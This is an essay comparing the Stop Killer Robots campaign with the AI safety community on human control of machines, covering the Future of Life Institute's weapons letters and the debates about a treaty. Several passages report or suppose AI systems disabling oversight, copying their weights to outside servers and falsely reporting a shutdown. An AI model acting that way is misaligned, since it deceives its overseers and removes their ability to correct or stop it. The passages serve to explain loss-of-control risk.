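# Stop Killer Robots and the AI safety community: where they agree and where they differ

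## The two movements and what each means by human control

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The AI safety community is a looser body of researchers, institutes, funders and advocates whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning harm on a global scale, with human extinction as the worst case. Both demand that humans stay in control of machines, but for different reasons. A machine can meet the campaign's standard for human control without meeting the safety community's, or the reverse.

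### The campaign and its treaty

According to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, representatives of seven NGOs met in New York in October 2012 and agreed to form the campaign, which launched publicly in London in April 2013. Some of the people involved had worked on earlier campaigns to ban weapons. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign until 2021, chairs the coalitions behind the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* also credits it with helping to win a pre-emptive ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995.

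Stop Killer Robots had 301 member organisations in 76 countries by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A steering committee of nine NGOs runs the coalition. They include Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and disarmament groups such as Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Article 36, a small British NGO that works on weapons law. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose members include roboticists, also has a seat, but no AI safety institute does.

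Stop Killer Robots' *our policies* proposes a treaty covering any weapon that applies force to a target based on sensor inputs rather than an immediate human command. The treaty would ban systems that do not allow for meaningful human control, for instance because users cannot limit where or how long the weapon operates, or because the type of target could change mid-mission without anyone's approval. It would also ban all systems that target people, "even when used with human control". Other weapons in scope would stay legal under rules on design and use, which would require users to understand both the weapon and the place where they intend to use it.

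The campaign does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots (2020) gives the examples of Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, which detect incoming rockets or missiles and shoot them down. These systems rely on sensors, but they operate within tight limits and fire at munitions, not people.

The main venue for debate on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 states parties, whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Its members have discussed the issue in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one government can keep treaty talks from opening, which was a risk at the review conference of November 2026.

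### Why the campaign objects

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), by Catherine Connolly, explains how such a weapon works. Sensors pick up heat, shape, weight or movement, and software compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description of what the weapon should attack. If they match, the weapon fires. The person who switched it on does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when. In effect the victim triggers the strike, much as a person stepping on an anti-personnel mine sets it off through its pressure plate. This similarity helps explain why the NGO Landmine Action was already backing a treaty in 2008 against machines that make their own targeting decisions.

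International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and Connolly argues that this requires a grasp of context and a capacity for doubt that no target profile has. Another objection is that it is unclear whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander would answer for an unlawful killing, a problem Stop Killer Robots calls an accountability gap. The campaign also expects biased systems to do the most harm to people who are already marginalised, and not only in war. Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use these weapons as well.

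An objection about dignity underlies the campaign's position. The campaign uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for the reduction of people to data that machines then use to make decisions harming them. Connolly applies the term to software that grades students, refuses loans or flags welfare claimants for fraud, and she places autonomous weapons at the severe end of the same scale. Stop Killer Robots told states in its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS 12 May* (2025) that weapons targeting people would be an extreme form of digital dehumanisation.

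Some of these objections are easier to rebut than others. Civilian harm and bias depend on how well the machines perform, so an engineer can promise better sensors, and governments that opposed a ban, including Russia and Israel, held that existing law was enough. The campaign also claims more on these points than its evidence supports. It says flatly that bias in AI cannot be eliminated, but its documented cases come mostly from facial recognition and policing. Greater accuracy does not answer the dignity objection, because a weapon with perfect sensors would still reduce a person to sensor data. But artillery also kills people whom nobody singled out, which is a problem for that objection. The best reply is probably that the gunner at least chose the place and time of the attack, which is an argument about human control.

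In 2025 Stop Killer Robots widened its mandate beyond autonomous weapons to AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and, more broadly, the automation of harm by armed actors. A decision-support system suggests targets and a human approves them, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The war in Gaza changed how the campaign saw these systems. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* cited reports that Israeli personnel had approved computer-suggested human targets in vast numbers, at high speed and with minimal scrutiny. The submission attributed this partly to automation bias, the human tendency to accept what a computer proposes. It argued that strikes approved this way are not far from strikes by an autonomous weapon.

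Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, describes the wider field as a "pipeline of harm". It begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent, continues as others misuse the data and feed them into algorithms, and can end with a weapon aimed at an individual. The treaty remains the campaign's main goal. The pipeline idea extends the campaign's concerns to civilian AI, but these are about surveillance and data protection, and hardly at all about the problems that most worry AI safety researchers.

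### Meaningful human control

The campaign's standard for the use of force is meaningful human control. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016) traces the phrase to Article 36, where Moyes was managing partner. The original wording was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and the last three words mean that a person must control each attack.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) bases the idea on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not provide that control. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives a simpler example of the second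 premise, in which a person who pushes a button every time a light comes on is "in the loop" but still does not provide meaningful control.

The test is therefore what the human knows and can limit, not whether a human is present. Roff and Moyes begin their list of requirements with predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The campaign's current policy adds limits on time and place, and requires a user who understands enough to foresee the effects and make a real moral and legal judgement. People must also answer for what the weapon does. The phrase itself does not settle how much understanding is enough or how large an area is too large. That vagueness may have helped it spread. The International Committee of the Red Cross used it in the title of a statement to states, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) extends it to self-driving cars, medical diagnosis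 and the courts. Even in those fields, much of the interest is in responsibility, because when something goes wrong, a person's responsibility is clear if they can prove that they met their reasonable duties of control.

### Alignment and loss of control

AI safety researchers start from a different worry, that training can leave an AI system with goals nobody intended. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

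The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two ways an AI system can end up pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. The developers may specify a goal that only approximates what they want, or the system may learn the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

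A misplaced coin is harmless, but the fear is that a far more capable system will have a wrong goal and the means to stop people from correcting it. The same report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more plainly as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively cede control.

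Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The laboratory evidence is suggestive but rather artificial. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. These experiments show that models can behave this way under pressure, but they are much weaker evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use.

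Anthony Aguirre makes the pessimistic case in "Control Inversion", a paper published in November 2025. He is at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also campaigns against autonomous weapons. He argues that as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, it will stop granting power to its owners, as a tool does, and begin absorbing power from them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, retells his analogy of a chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The staff mean well, but they cannot wait, so they find ways to route decisions around the boss.

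The main question is whether a difference in speed and depth of thought is enough by itself to defeat control. Aguirre thinks that it makes control "either impossible or meaningless". A sceptic can answer that owners already use audits and fixed rules to govern organisations they cannot follow in detail, though this assumes that somebody can still check the auditors. Either way, the sleepy executive who signs whatever arrives is much like Article 36's soldier with the button, and here the two movements are describing the same failure.

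### Where the two ideas part

The two movements mostly mean different things by human control. The campaign wants people to control each specific use of force, including where it happens and how long it lasts. Safety researchers want people to control the AI system itself, across everything it does. Aguirre is mainly concerned with systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability. In *Keep the Future Human*, he notes that a system may be autonomous and still limited in scope, which is a fair description of most autonomous weapons.

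The two movements also differ on who must be in control. Meaningful human control requires an identifiable user or commander who can answer for the attack. Loss of control, by definition, occurs only when no one controls the system, so a developer or government with a working off switch is enough to avert it. The campaign's treaty could therefore outlaw a weapon that an army fully controls in the AI safety sense.

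The two movements therefore focus on different times. The campaign looks at the period before and during an attack, when a user decides to activate the weapon and sets its limits. Safety researchers care about training and testing, but they define control by whether people can still correct the system after something has gone wrong. The movements also count failure differently. For the campaign, one person killed without a human judgement is a failure, even if the army withdraws the weapon the next morning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explicitly separates loss of control from the misbehaviour of today's systems, because people can still recover from that.

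Suppose a sentry gun's makers program it to fire at any human-sized heat source inside a fence, and it kills someone who climbs over. The software had no hidden goal, it did what its designers intended, and a guard could have switched it off at any time, so there is no alignment failure to study. For Stop Killer Robots, this is close to the central case because the machine targets people, and making the gun more reliable would not resolve the campaign's objection.

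Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and its operators decide to replace it. The agent disables the monitoring software, copies itself to outside machines and reports that the shutdown went as planned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes crude laboratory versions of such behaviour, including a model that copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. Safety researchers would treat a real case as an emergency. The campaign's treaty would not cover it, since the agent applies no force and has no target.

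Both movements worry about weapons that keep learning in the field. Suppose engineers train an armed drone to recognise tanks, using footage in which the tanks are nearly always on roads, and the drone goes on adjusting its target profile after deployment. After a week, its operators cannot say whether it will attack a tractor. Militaries have reasons to take this risk, and CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* describes states pursuing a competitive advantage while appearing overconfident that they remain fully in control. The drone would fall under the campaign's first ban because its target type can change without human approval. An alignment researcher would see the same problem as in the coin experiment: the drone may have learned to target vehicles on roads rather than tanks.

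Even so, the two movements only partly agree. If engineers made the drone fully predictable and an army then sent it against infantry, the campaign would still object, even though the alignment problem would be gone. One erratic drone is also not a loss of control in the strict sense, since its battery runs out and its owners can ground the others. The campaign does warn that very fast, unpredictable weapons could make a conflict spiral out of control. That comes closer to catastrophe, but people would have lost control of the war rather than of the AI.

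## The Future of Life Institute's campaign against autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute came out of the AI safety community. Its founders, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, set it up in 2014 to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Within about a year it was also calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. It started with its own arguments and only later took up more of those made by Stop Killer Robots.

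### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the institute, then run by volunteers, held a three-day conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Tallinn and Elon Musk attended, and Musk soon afterwards gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. According to *Artificial intelligence research call*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the coalition's name at the time), the institute also invited Heather Roff to speak about autonomous weapons. Roff belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the campaign, and she later wrote with Moyes on meaningful human control.

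After the conference, the institute issued an open letter calling for AI that is "robust and beneficial", with a 12-page research agenda attached. Tegmark helped write the agenda, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. It divides the work of making AI robust into verification, validity, security and control. It defines control as keeping "meaningful human control over an AI system after it begins to operate", or more informally: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, but the agenda uses it out of concern about losing control of AI systems.

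Two pages later, the agenda applied the phrase to weapons. It said that for vehicles and weapons platforms it "may be desirable" to keep a human in the loop or on the loop, or to use some other protocol, and it left open how to define meaningful human control over weapons. The campaign would almost certainly have used stronger wording. The agenda treated a weapon as another machine that had to behave as intended, like a self-driving car.

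The campaign welcomed the letter anyway and was glad that its research priorities included weapons. The campaign was also seeking out AI researchers itself. Later that month, Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch was due to debate the roboticist Ron Arkin at a large AI conference in Texas. By the summer, the institute had chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, according to its *Summer 2015 Newsletter*. Most of the money was for AI safety, but NBC News' *Elon Musk-backed Group Awards Millions in Grants to Keep Us Safe* mentions a project on keeping AI-driven weapons under meaningful human control.

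### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

On 28 July 2015 Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, presented an open letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and Tegmark wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that the Future of Life Institute had "helped organize" it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) reported that 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people had signed, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff. Tallinn and Huw Price, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, also signed, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

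The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It warned of an arms race in which, if one major military power pushes ahead, others will follow. Because the weapons need no rare materials, it argued, every significant power will mass-produce them, and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They will then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The researchers who signed it also had a professional interest in a ban, since they feared that AI weapons would provoke a public backlash and hold back useful work in their field.

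This letter leaves out most of the campaign's case, including whether a machine can tell civilians from combatants, who answers for an unlawful killing, and the dignity of the victims. The signatories worried about who would get hold of weapons that work well and how those people would use them.

The campaign argued from law and dignity, but it also shared the institute's security concerns. A week after the letter, Scientific American published *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay by Peter Asaro, who is now the campaign's vice-chair. He wrote on behalf of "our coalition", then 54 NGOs in 25 countries. Asaro made the legal and moral arguments, but he also took up the arms race argument from the institute's letter and went further. He warned that autonomous weapons might start or escalate a war without any human decision, and that battles between them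 would be unpredictable and could end in the mass destruction of civilians and the environment. The letter's signatories had ranked the weapons with gunpowder and nuclear arms as a revolution in warfare, but they had not called them weapons of mass destruction.

Asaro also compared the letter to Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 appeal against nuclear weapons. The Pugwash Conferences, which grew out of that appeal, sat on the campaign's steering committee at the time. So the campaign had its own link to an older movement of scientists against global catastrophe.

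Walsh was also a key organiser of the next letter, which he released in Melbourne in August 2017. Its signatories were 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries, including Musk, Hassabis and the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They addressed it to the CCW, whose new group of governmental experts was due to meet that week but could not because some states had not paid their dues. Brazil owed most of the money, according to *Report on Activities*, the campaign coordinator's account of that year's diplomacy (Wareham 2018). Brazil paid later in the year and called for a ban when the experts met in November.

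The founders who signed the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) warned of wars too fast for people to comprehend, and of weapons that terrorists could use and hackers could take over. They urged governments to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but never used the word "ban". The demand for a ban appeared in the University of New South Wales's press release, and the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* noted, despite its headline, that the letter was more cautious.

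The signatories had different reasons for signing. In the press release, Russell warned of new weapons of mass destruction in the form of "vast swarms of lethal microdrones". Bengio cited his sense of ethics first, then the danger of escalation. Ryan Gariepy, whose firm Clearpath Robotics had until then been the only company to call for a ban, said that autonomous weapons were on the cusp of development while other feared kinds of AI remained "in the realm of science fiction". An institute founded to reduce existential risk could hardly agree with that, and his remark suggests that the weapons letters attracted engineers who did not share the institute's larger fears.

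Some of the press confused the two groups. BetaNews' *Elon Musk and other tech leaders form The Campaign to Stop Killer* reported that Musk and 114 other chief executives had created the campaign, but NGOs had launched it four years earlier.

### *Slaughterbots*

Russell and the institute then made *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute drama in which a technology executive shows an audience palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive charge. He boasts that $25 million worth of the drones could kill half a city, "the bad half". Unknown attackers later use them to murder politicians and student activists. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists.

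The institute paid for the film. Russell presented it in Geneva in November 2017, at an event that the campaign hosted during the CCW experts' meeting (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). Wareham recorded that Sean Legassick of DeepMind told governments at the same meeting that his company supported a ban. Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet* mistakenly credited the film to the campaign.

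*Slaughterbots* drew more than two million views on YouTube. ICT4Peace, which took part in the meeting, thought it "set the tone for the public debate", although the diplomats inside were still discussing basics. Matt McFarland of CNN found the video sensationalistic and observed that the same people had been writing about "armed quadcopters" two years earlier.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attacked the film's premise in *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. If bigger drones blasted holes in the walls, several layers of defence could be used against them. He also doubted that a treaty would solve the problem, because it would not stop terrorists from building crude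 robotic weapons at home and might not even cover the drones in the film, which kill fairly selectively.

Russell, Tegmark, Aguirre and Ariel Conn replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable" weapons of mass destruction, with which an attacker could kill more people by launching more drones, without recruiting more soldiers. They argued that history contradicted Scharre's view of bans, and they called it wishful thinking to expect more security from an unregulated arms race.

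A few months later, a Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram shaped charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of survival. The test supports the film on what one drone could do to one person, but Scharre's objection was about how many drones would get through. *The Economist* thought such drones might become feasible in the foreseeable future but doubted that arms control would prevent them.

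Tegmark had offered an answer about terrorists before Scharre wrote. He told Cussins that the ban on biological weapons created such a stigma that there are almost no bioterror attacks today, even though some states cheated. The comparison is a bit shaky, because the 2015 letter's whole case was that autonomous weapons would be cheap and easy to produce, and effective biological weapons have historically been much harder to make.

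Scharre's point about the scope of a treaty was a good one in 2017, when the usual demand was for a ban on weapons outside meaningful human control, because in the film a human does choose the kind of person the drones will kill. The campaign's present policy closes this gap, since it would outlaw any autonomous weapon that targets people. The institute changed its demands too, and called on the UN for the same ban in a 2021 sequel to the film.

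### The 2018 pledge

The institute next asked researchers and companies to restrict their own work. Dozens of AI experts had set a precedent earlier in 2018 by boycotting the South Korean university KAIST over its work with a defence firm, as Meyer (2018) recalls in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*. The university denied working on killer robots and promised not to research autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control.

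Tegmark announced the pledge in Stockholm in July 2018. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it by then, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018). They promised neither to take part in nor to support developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and they asked governments to pass strong laws against them. DeepMind signed as a company. The pledge has no means of enforcement.

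The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* begins with a moral principle that neither earlier letter contained, that people should never delegate "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. The reason it gives is that other people, or nobody at all, would be to blame for what the machine decided. The signatories also make what they call a "pragmatic" argument that autonomous weapons would remove the risk and difficulty of killing and make the killer hard to trace, and that a single group could set off an arms race. They thought the weapons would be especially oppressive when combined with surveillance and data systems, a concern close to the "pipeline of harm" that the campaign described years later.

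This was much closer to the campaign's case, although in public the institute's leaders still talked mostly about security. Tallinn told Gizmodo that weapons without human operators are the "perfect tool" for terrorists and rogue states, because an attack takes few people and is hard to attribute. Common Dreams (2018) quoted Aguirre as hoping to avoid an arms race or a future with "robots flying around killing everybody".

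### Ties to the campaign

Several organisations from the campaign signed the pledge, including Article 36 and the campaign's New Zealand branch. UNA-UK, the British United Nations association and a campaign member, promoted it, and the institute's pledge page refers readers to the campaign's website for more information. These links and the Geneva screening, the clearest joint event, show real cooperation between the two organisations.

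It is unclear whether the Future of Life Institute is, or ever was, a member organisation of Stop Killer Robots. The institute has no seat on the campaign's steering committee, and Stop Killer Robots does not mention the institute in its annual report for 2025.

A financial link between Stop Killer Robots and the Future of Life Institute is possible, but their accounts of their funding give no evidence of one. Stop Killer Robots took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs between August 2025, when it began operating as an independent association, and the end of that year. It received most of its 2025 funding through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, and its report does not name the original donors. The Future of Life Institute is funded by an endowment from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a large gift in 2021, and it states that it takes no donations from AI companies.

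### Weapons and superintelligence

The institute's pledge page still directs readers to *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a website with a monthly newsletter and a database of the most concerning weapons on sale or in development. The site opens with unpredictability, escalation and proliferation, and describes some of these weapons as "Slaughterbots" and weapons of mass destruction. But it also covers biased facial recognition, the accountability gap, humanitarian law and the inability of algorithms to grasp the value of a human life. It includes nearly all of Stop Killer Robots' arguments, though in a different order.

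Weapons now look like a small part of the institute's public work. The headline items in its July, August and September 2026 newsletters included global AI governance, a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI, an index of company safety practices and a child safety lawsuit, but nothing on autonomous weapons. The institute still comments on military AI. In February 2026, Tegmark responded to the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic by asking lawmakers to put red lines into law.

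The institute's biggest recent appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, about AI that would far surpass people at nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute's *All Open Letters* shows 134,015 signatures for it, roughly four times as many as the 2015 weapons letter has collected. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. They would therefore accept it under those conditions, whereas signatories of the weapons pledge hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well people can control it.

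## Would a ban reduce catastrophic risk?

People who work on catastrophic risk disagree about whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would lower it. In his 2020 essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, Anthony Aguirre argued that it would. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites popular with AI safety researchers, because he had the impression that some people in those circles doubted the issue's importance.

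His most thorough critic was Kyle Bogosian, who posts as kbog and had served in a field artillery unit. In 2017 he called a ban a "foolhardy dream". In a longer review in 2019, he concluded that the weapons were more likely to do good than harm, though he allowed that a reasonable person could be neutral.

Aguirre wanted states to start by prohibiting weapons like the small drones in *Slaughterbots*, to leave most missile defences alone and to negotiate over the rest. His proposal was fairly close to the campaign's treaty, but his reasons were different. He called it "a deep moral error" to let machines decide to kill, but added that such concerns were not the most important ones if the aim is to do the most good overall. His main arguments were that a treaty would be practice for governing AGI, that some of these weapons could kill on a massive scale, and that they make war more likely.

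### A rehearsal for governing AGI

Autonomous weapons and AGI pose similar political problems. In both cases, rivals race each other, work in secret and build systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Any serious agreement on AGI would probably need the consent of armed forces, but the civilian bodies that discuss AI governance, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military matters. Aguirre thought weapons were the easiest place to start because most AI researchers opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons and few companies made money from them.

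Bogosian doubted that the lesson would carry over. He asked what anyone had learned about AGI from the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which in a sense already prohibits one kind of autonomous weapon. Aguirre answered that the better comparison was the Biological Weapons Convention, from which he thought governments had learned something about managing a dangerous technology together.

The choice of comparison matters a lot because the United States, Russia and China all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention but never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Stop Killer Robots, which has its roots in the landmine campaign, could count a treaty without the major powers as a success. But the kind of AGI agreement Aguirre wants would achieve very little without the leading AI powers. The Biological Weapons Convention, his preferred model, also has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret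 weapons programme after joining it. Checking compliance may well be the hardest part of an AGI treaty, and the convention provides little experience of how to do it.

Bogosian also expected defence companies to lobby for the weapons as they became more useful, and he thought governments would find it easier to agree on civilian AI or supercomputing than on weapons. Aguirre replied that an agreement on something armies do not care about would prove little. Bogosian's forecast about lobbying looks better than Aguirre's belief that corporate interest was weak. The Pentagon requested more than $3 billion for AI-related activities in 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Report on Autonomous Weapons and AI Policy* (2024). The Geneva review conference of November 2026 was a direct test of whether governments find it easy to agree on weapons.

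Another of Bogosian's objections is weaker now than it was in 2020. He argued that a weapons ban would set the wrong example because "we don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI", only for its safe development. That was a fair description of most safety advocates' position in 2020. But the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, and for people who signed it, a precedent for prohibiting a kind of AI is an advantage. The objection still applies to researchers who want AGI built carefully and soon.

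Bogosian proposed pushing for safety standards instead. He argued that armies would test lethal machines more strictly than anyone tests civilian software, and that their methods would spread. Aguirre replied that a partial ban would leave plenty of defensive and non-lethal systems to practise on. The bigger problem is that armies may be less careful than Bogosian assumed. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, found that many still lacked clear safety or ethics standards for buying and developing military AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) treats standards as part of regulation and argues that rules will work only if they reflect how AI models behave, for example how unreliable they become in unfamiliar surroundings.

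### Doubts about legislation and campaigning

Commenters on LessWrong were sceptical for other reasons. One expected that a treaty would improve neither the military use of machine learning nor the development of AGI, and would use up goodwill that later rules would need. He saw at least a 30% chance that the first powerful AGI would come from science, engineering or commerce, where a treaty about warfare would be the wrong tool. Aguirre doubted that goodwill runs out this way, but conceded that his work on weapons would matter less if AGI came from the private sector. Private companies have built the leading AI systems so far.

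The same commenter thought the line between autonomous and other weapons was too hard to draw. He saw no point in requiring a human in the loop if that meant somebody in an office pressing "confirm" without understanding the decision. Stop Killer Robots would agree, since Article 36 made the same complaint in 2013. Its answer, meaningful human control, is a better standard but harder to write into law, so it only partly meets the objection. Aguirre said the difficulty was no reason to give up, and that experts had come up with good ideas once they sat down together.

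A second commenter thought that most regulation does more harm than good. He disliked the institute's viral films and feared that if it pushed through a bad weapons law, governments would trust safety advocates less on AGI. Aguirre replied that there is no neutral default, because armies will adopt some policy on these weapons whether or not anyone campaigns. He also thought arms control treaties were a fairer comparison than business regulation, and that a well-designed treaty could do only mild harm while an arms race could end in disaster. This is a good reply to a general dislike of regulation but a weaker one to the worry about trust, because Aguirre assumed a well-designed treaty when the commenters had asked to see a workable proposal before any campaign.

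Bogosian's objection was more political. He argued that activists campaign mostly in Western democracies, so they weaken those countries' armies but not China's or Russia's. His main example was Google, which quit the Pentagon's Project Maven after employees protested, even though humans fully supervised the strikes the project supported. He advised opponents of the weapons to work directly for a treaty and stop stirring up public hostility. Aguirre found this strange, since a country must be willing in principle to give up a weapon before it can agree with others to do so. Bogosian accepted that, but said he had been objecting to telling people to refuse the work before any agreement existed. He added that a government needs a credible threat to build the weapon if it wants rivals to bargain.

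His objection therefore applies much more to the institute's 2018 pledge than to a treaty. A treaty binds every state that joins, while individual researchers and companies that sign the pledge agree to stop now, whatever their counterparts in China or Russia do.

### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Aguirre and his co-authors had already told Scharre that small armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction. In his 2020 essay, Aguirre argues that people would be more likely to use these drones than nuclear weapons, because drones leave buildings standing and can single out a particular group, which may ease an attacker's conscience.

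Bogosian replied that, three years after *Slaughterbots*, nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were neither easy to make nor very useful. He expected defences to improve along with the drones, and he thought only a state could produce enough drones. Aguirre agreed that small states were a greater danger than terrorist groups, but warned that manufacturers export weapons and that weapons change hands. He also referred Bogosian to a PAX report that covered Turkey's Kargu drones.

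The claim that nobody was building such drones soon looked doubtful. Maas and colleagues cite a 2021 UN report suggesting that a Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human direction, and Israel's use of a drone swarm to find and strike targets in Gaza in May 2021. Russell (2022) counted more than a dozen countries developing advanced autonomous weapons. By May 2025, Stop Killer Robots was telling states that the weapons were no longer a future problem, citing reports from Gaza and Ukraine. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a drone was operating autonomously in a given attack, and none of these systems comes close to letting one person destroy a city.

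Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity*, set out four conditions under which drone swarms would become a global catastrophic risk. AGI would have to arrive late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing, drones would have to cost less than a dollar each, defences would have to lag behind, and armies would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians. He thought swarms alone were unlikely to threaten human survival but could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war.

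Maas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a lower threshold of at least a million deaths across several world regions within a few years. They accepted that swarms might one day cause mass casualties in a city but thought a global catastrophe unlikely in the near future, partly because states already have nuclear weapons and partly because nobody made enough military drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that figure obsolete, since both sides now build small attack drones in enormous numbers, although people still pilot most of them. This weakens the argument about production but not the one about nuclear weapons.

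### Whether the weapons make war more likely

Aguirre's third argument applies even if swarms cannot destroy cities. He expects leaders to use force more readily when they risk no soldiers and can hide who attacked. He worries most about autonomous weapons fighting each other. Armies want their own weapons to behave predictably, but enemies can exploit that, so designers have a reason to make the weapons less predictable. They also have a reason to make them faster. Two such forces could start a battle that neither government intended and that no human could stop in time.

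*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) predicts that autonomous weapons will lead to more small conflicts between well-matched rivals, and that these could grow into larger wars. It also predicts that a strong country attacking a weak one will face less opposition at home, because fewer of its own soldiers will die.

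Bogosian accepted that machines react faster and could escalate a clash more quickly. But he thought that losing machines had less "political sting" than losing soldiers, because one government can pay another for a destroyed drone. He compared accidental battles between machines to stock market flash crashes, which often do not lead to recessions. He added that body armour also makes war less dangerous for soldiers, and that nobody wants to ban it.

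He made a simple calculation for ordinary wars. If half of those who die in a war are civilians and machines replace every soldier, each war kills half as many people, so wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose. If three-quarters of the dead are civilians, an increase of more than a third in their frequency would be enough. He thought both increases unlikely. The calculation is reasonable for the wars it covers, but it leaves out the small chance that one of them turns nuclear.

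Bogosian also saw a contradiction between Aguirre's claims that the weapons risk dangerous escalation and that they seem safe to the people using them. But a commander may see little danger in sending a drone across a border because no pilot can die, even though the other side's response could put the whole country at risk.

### Counting the expected deaths

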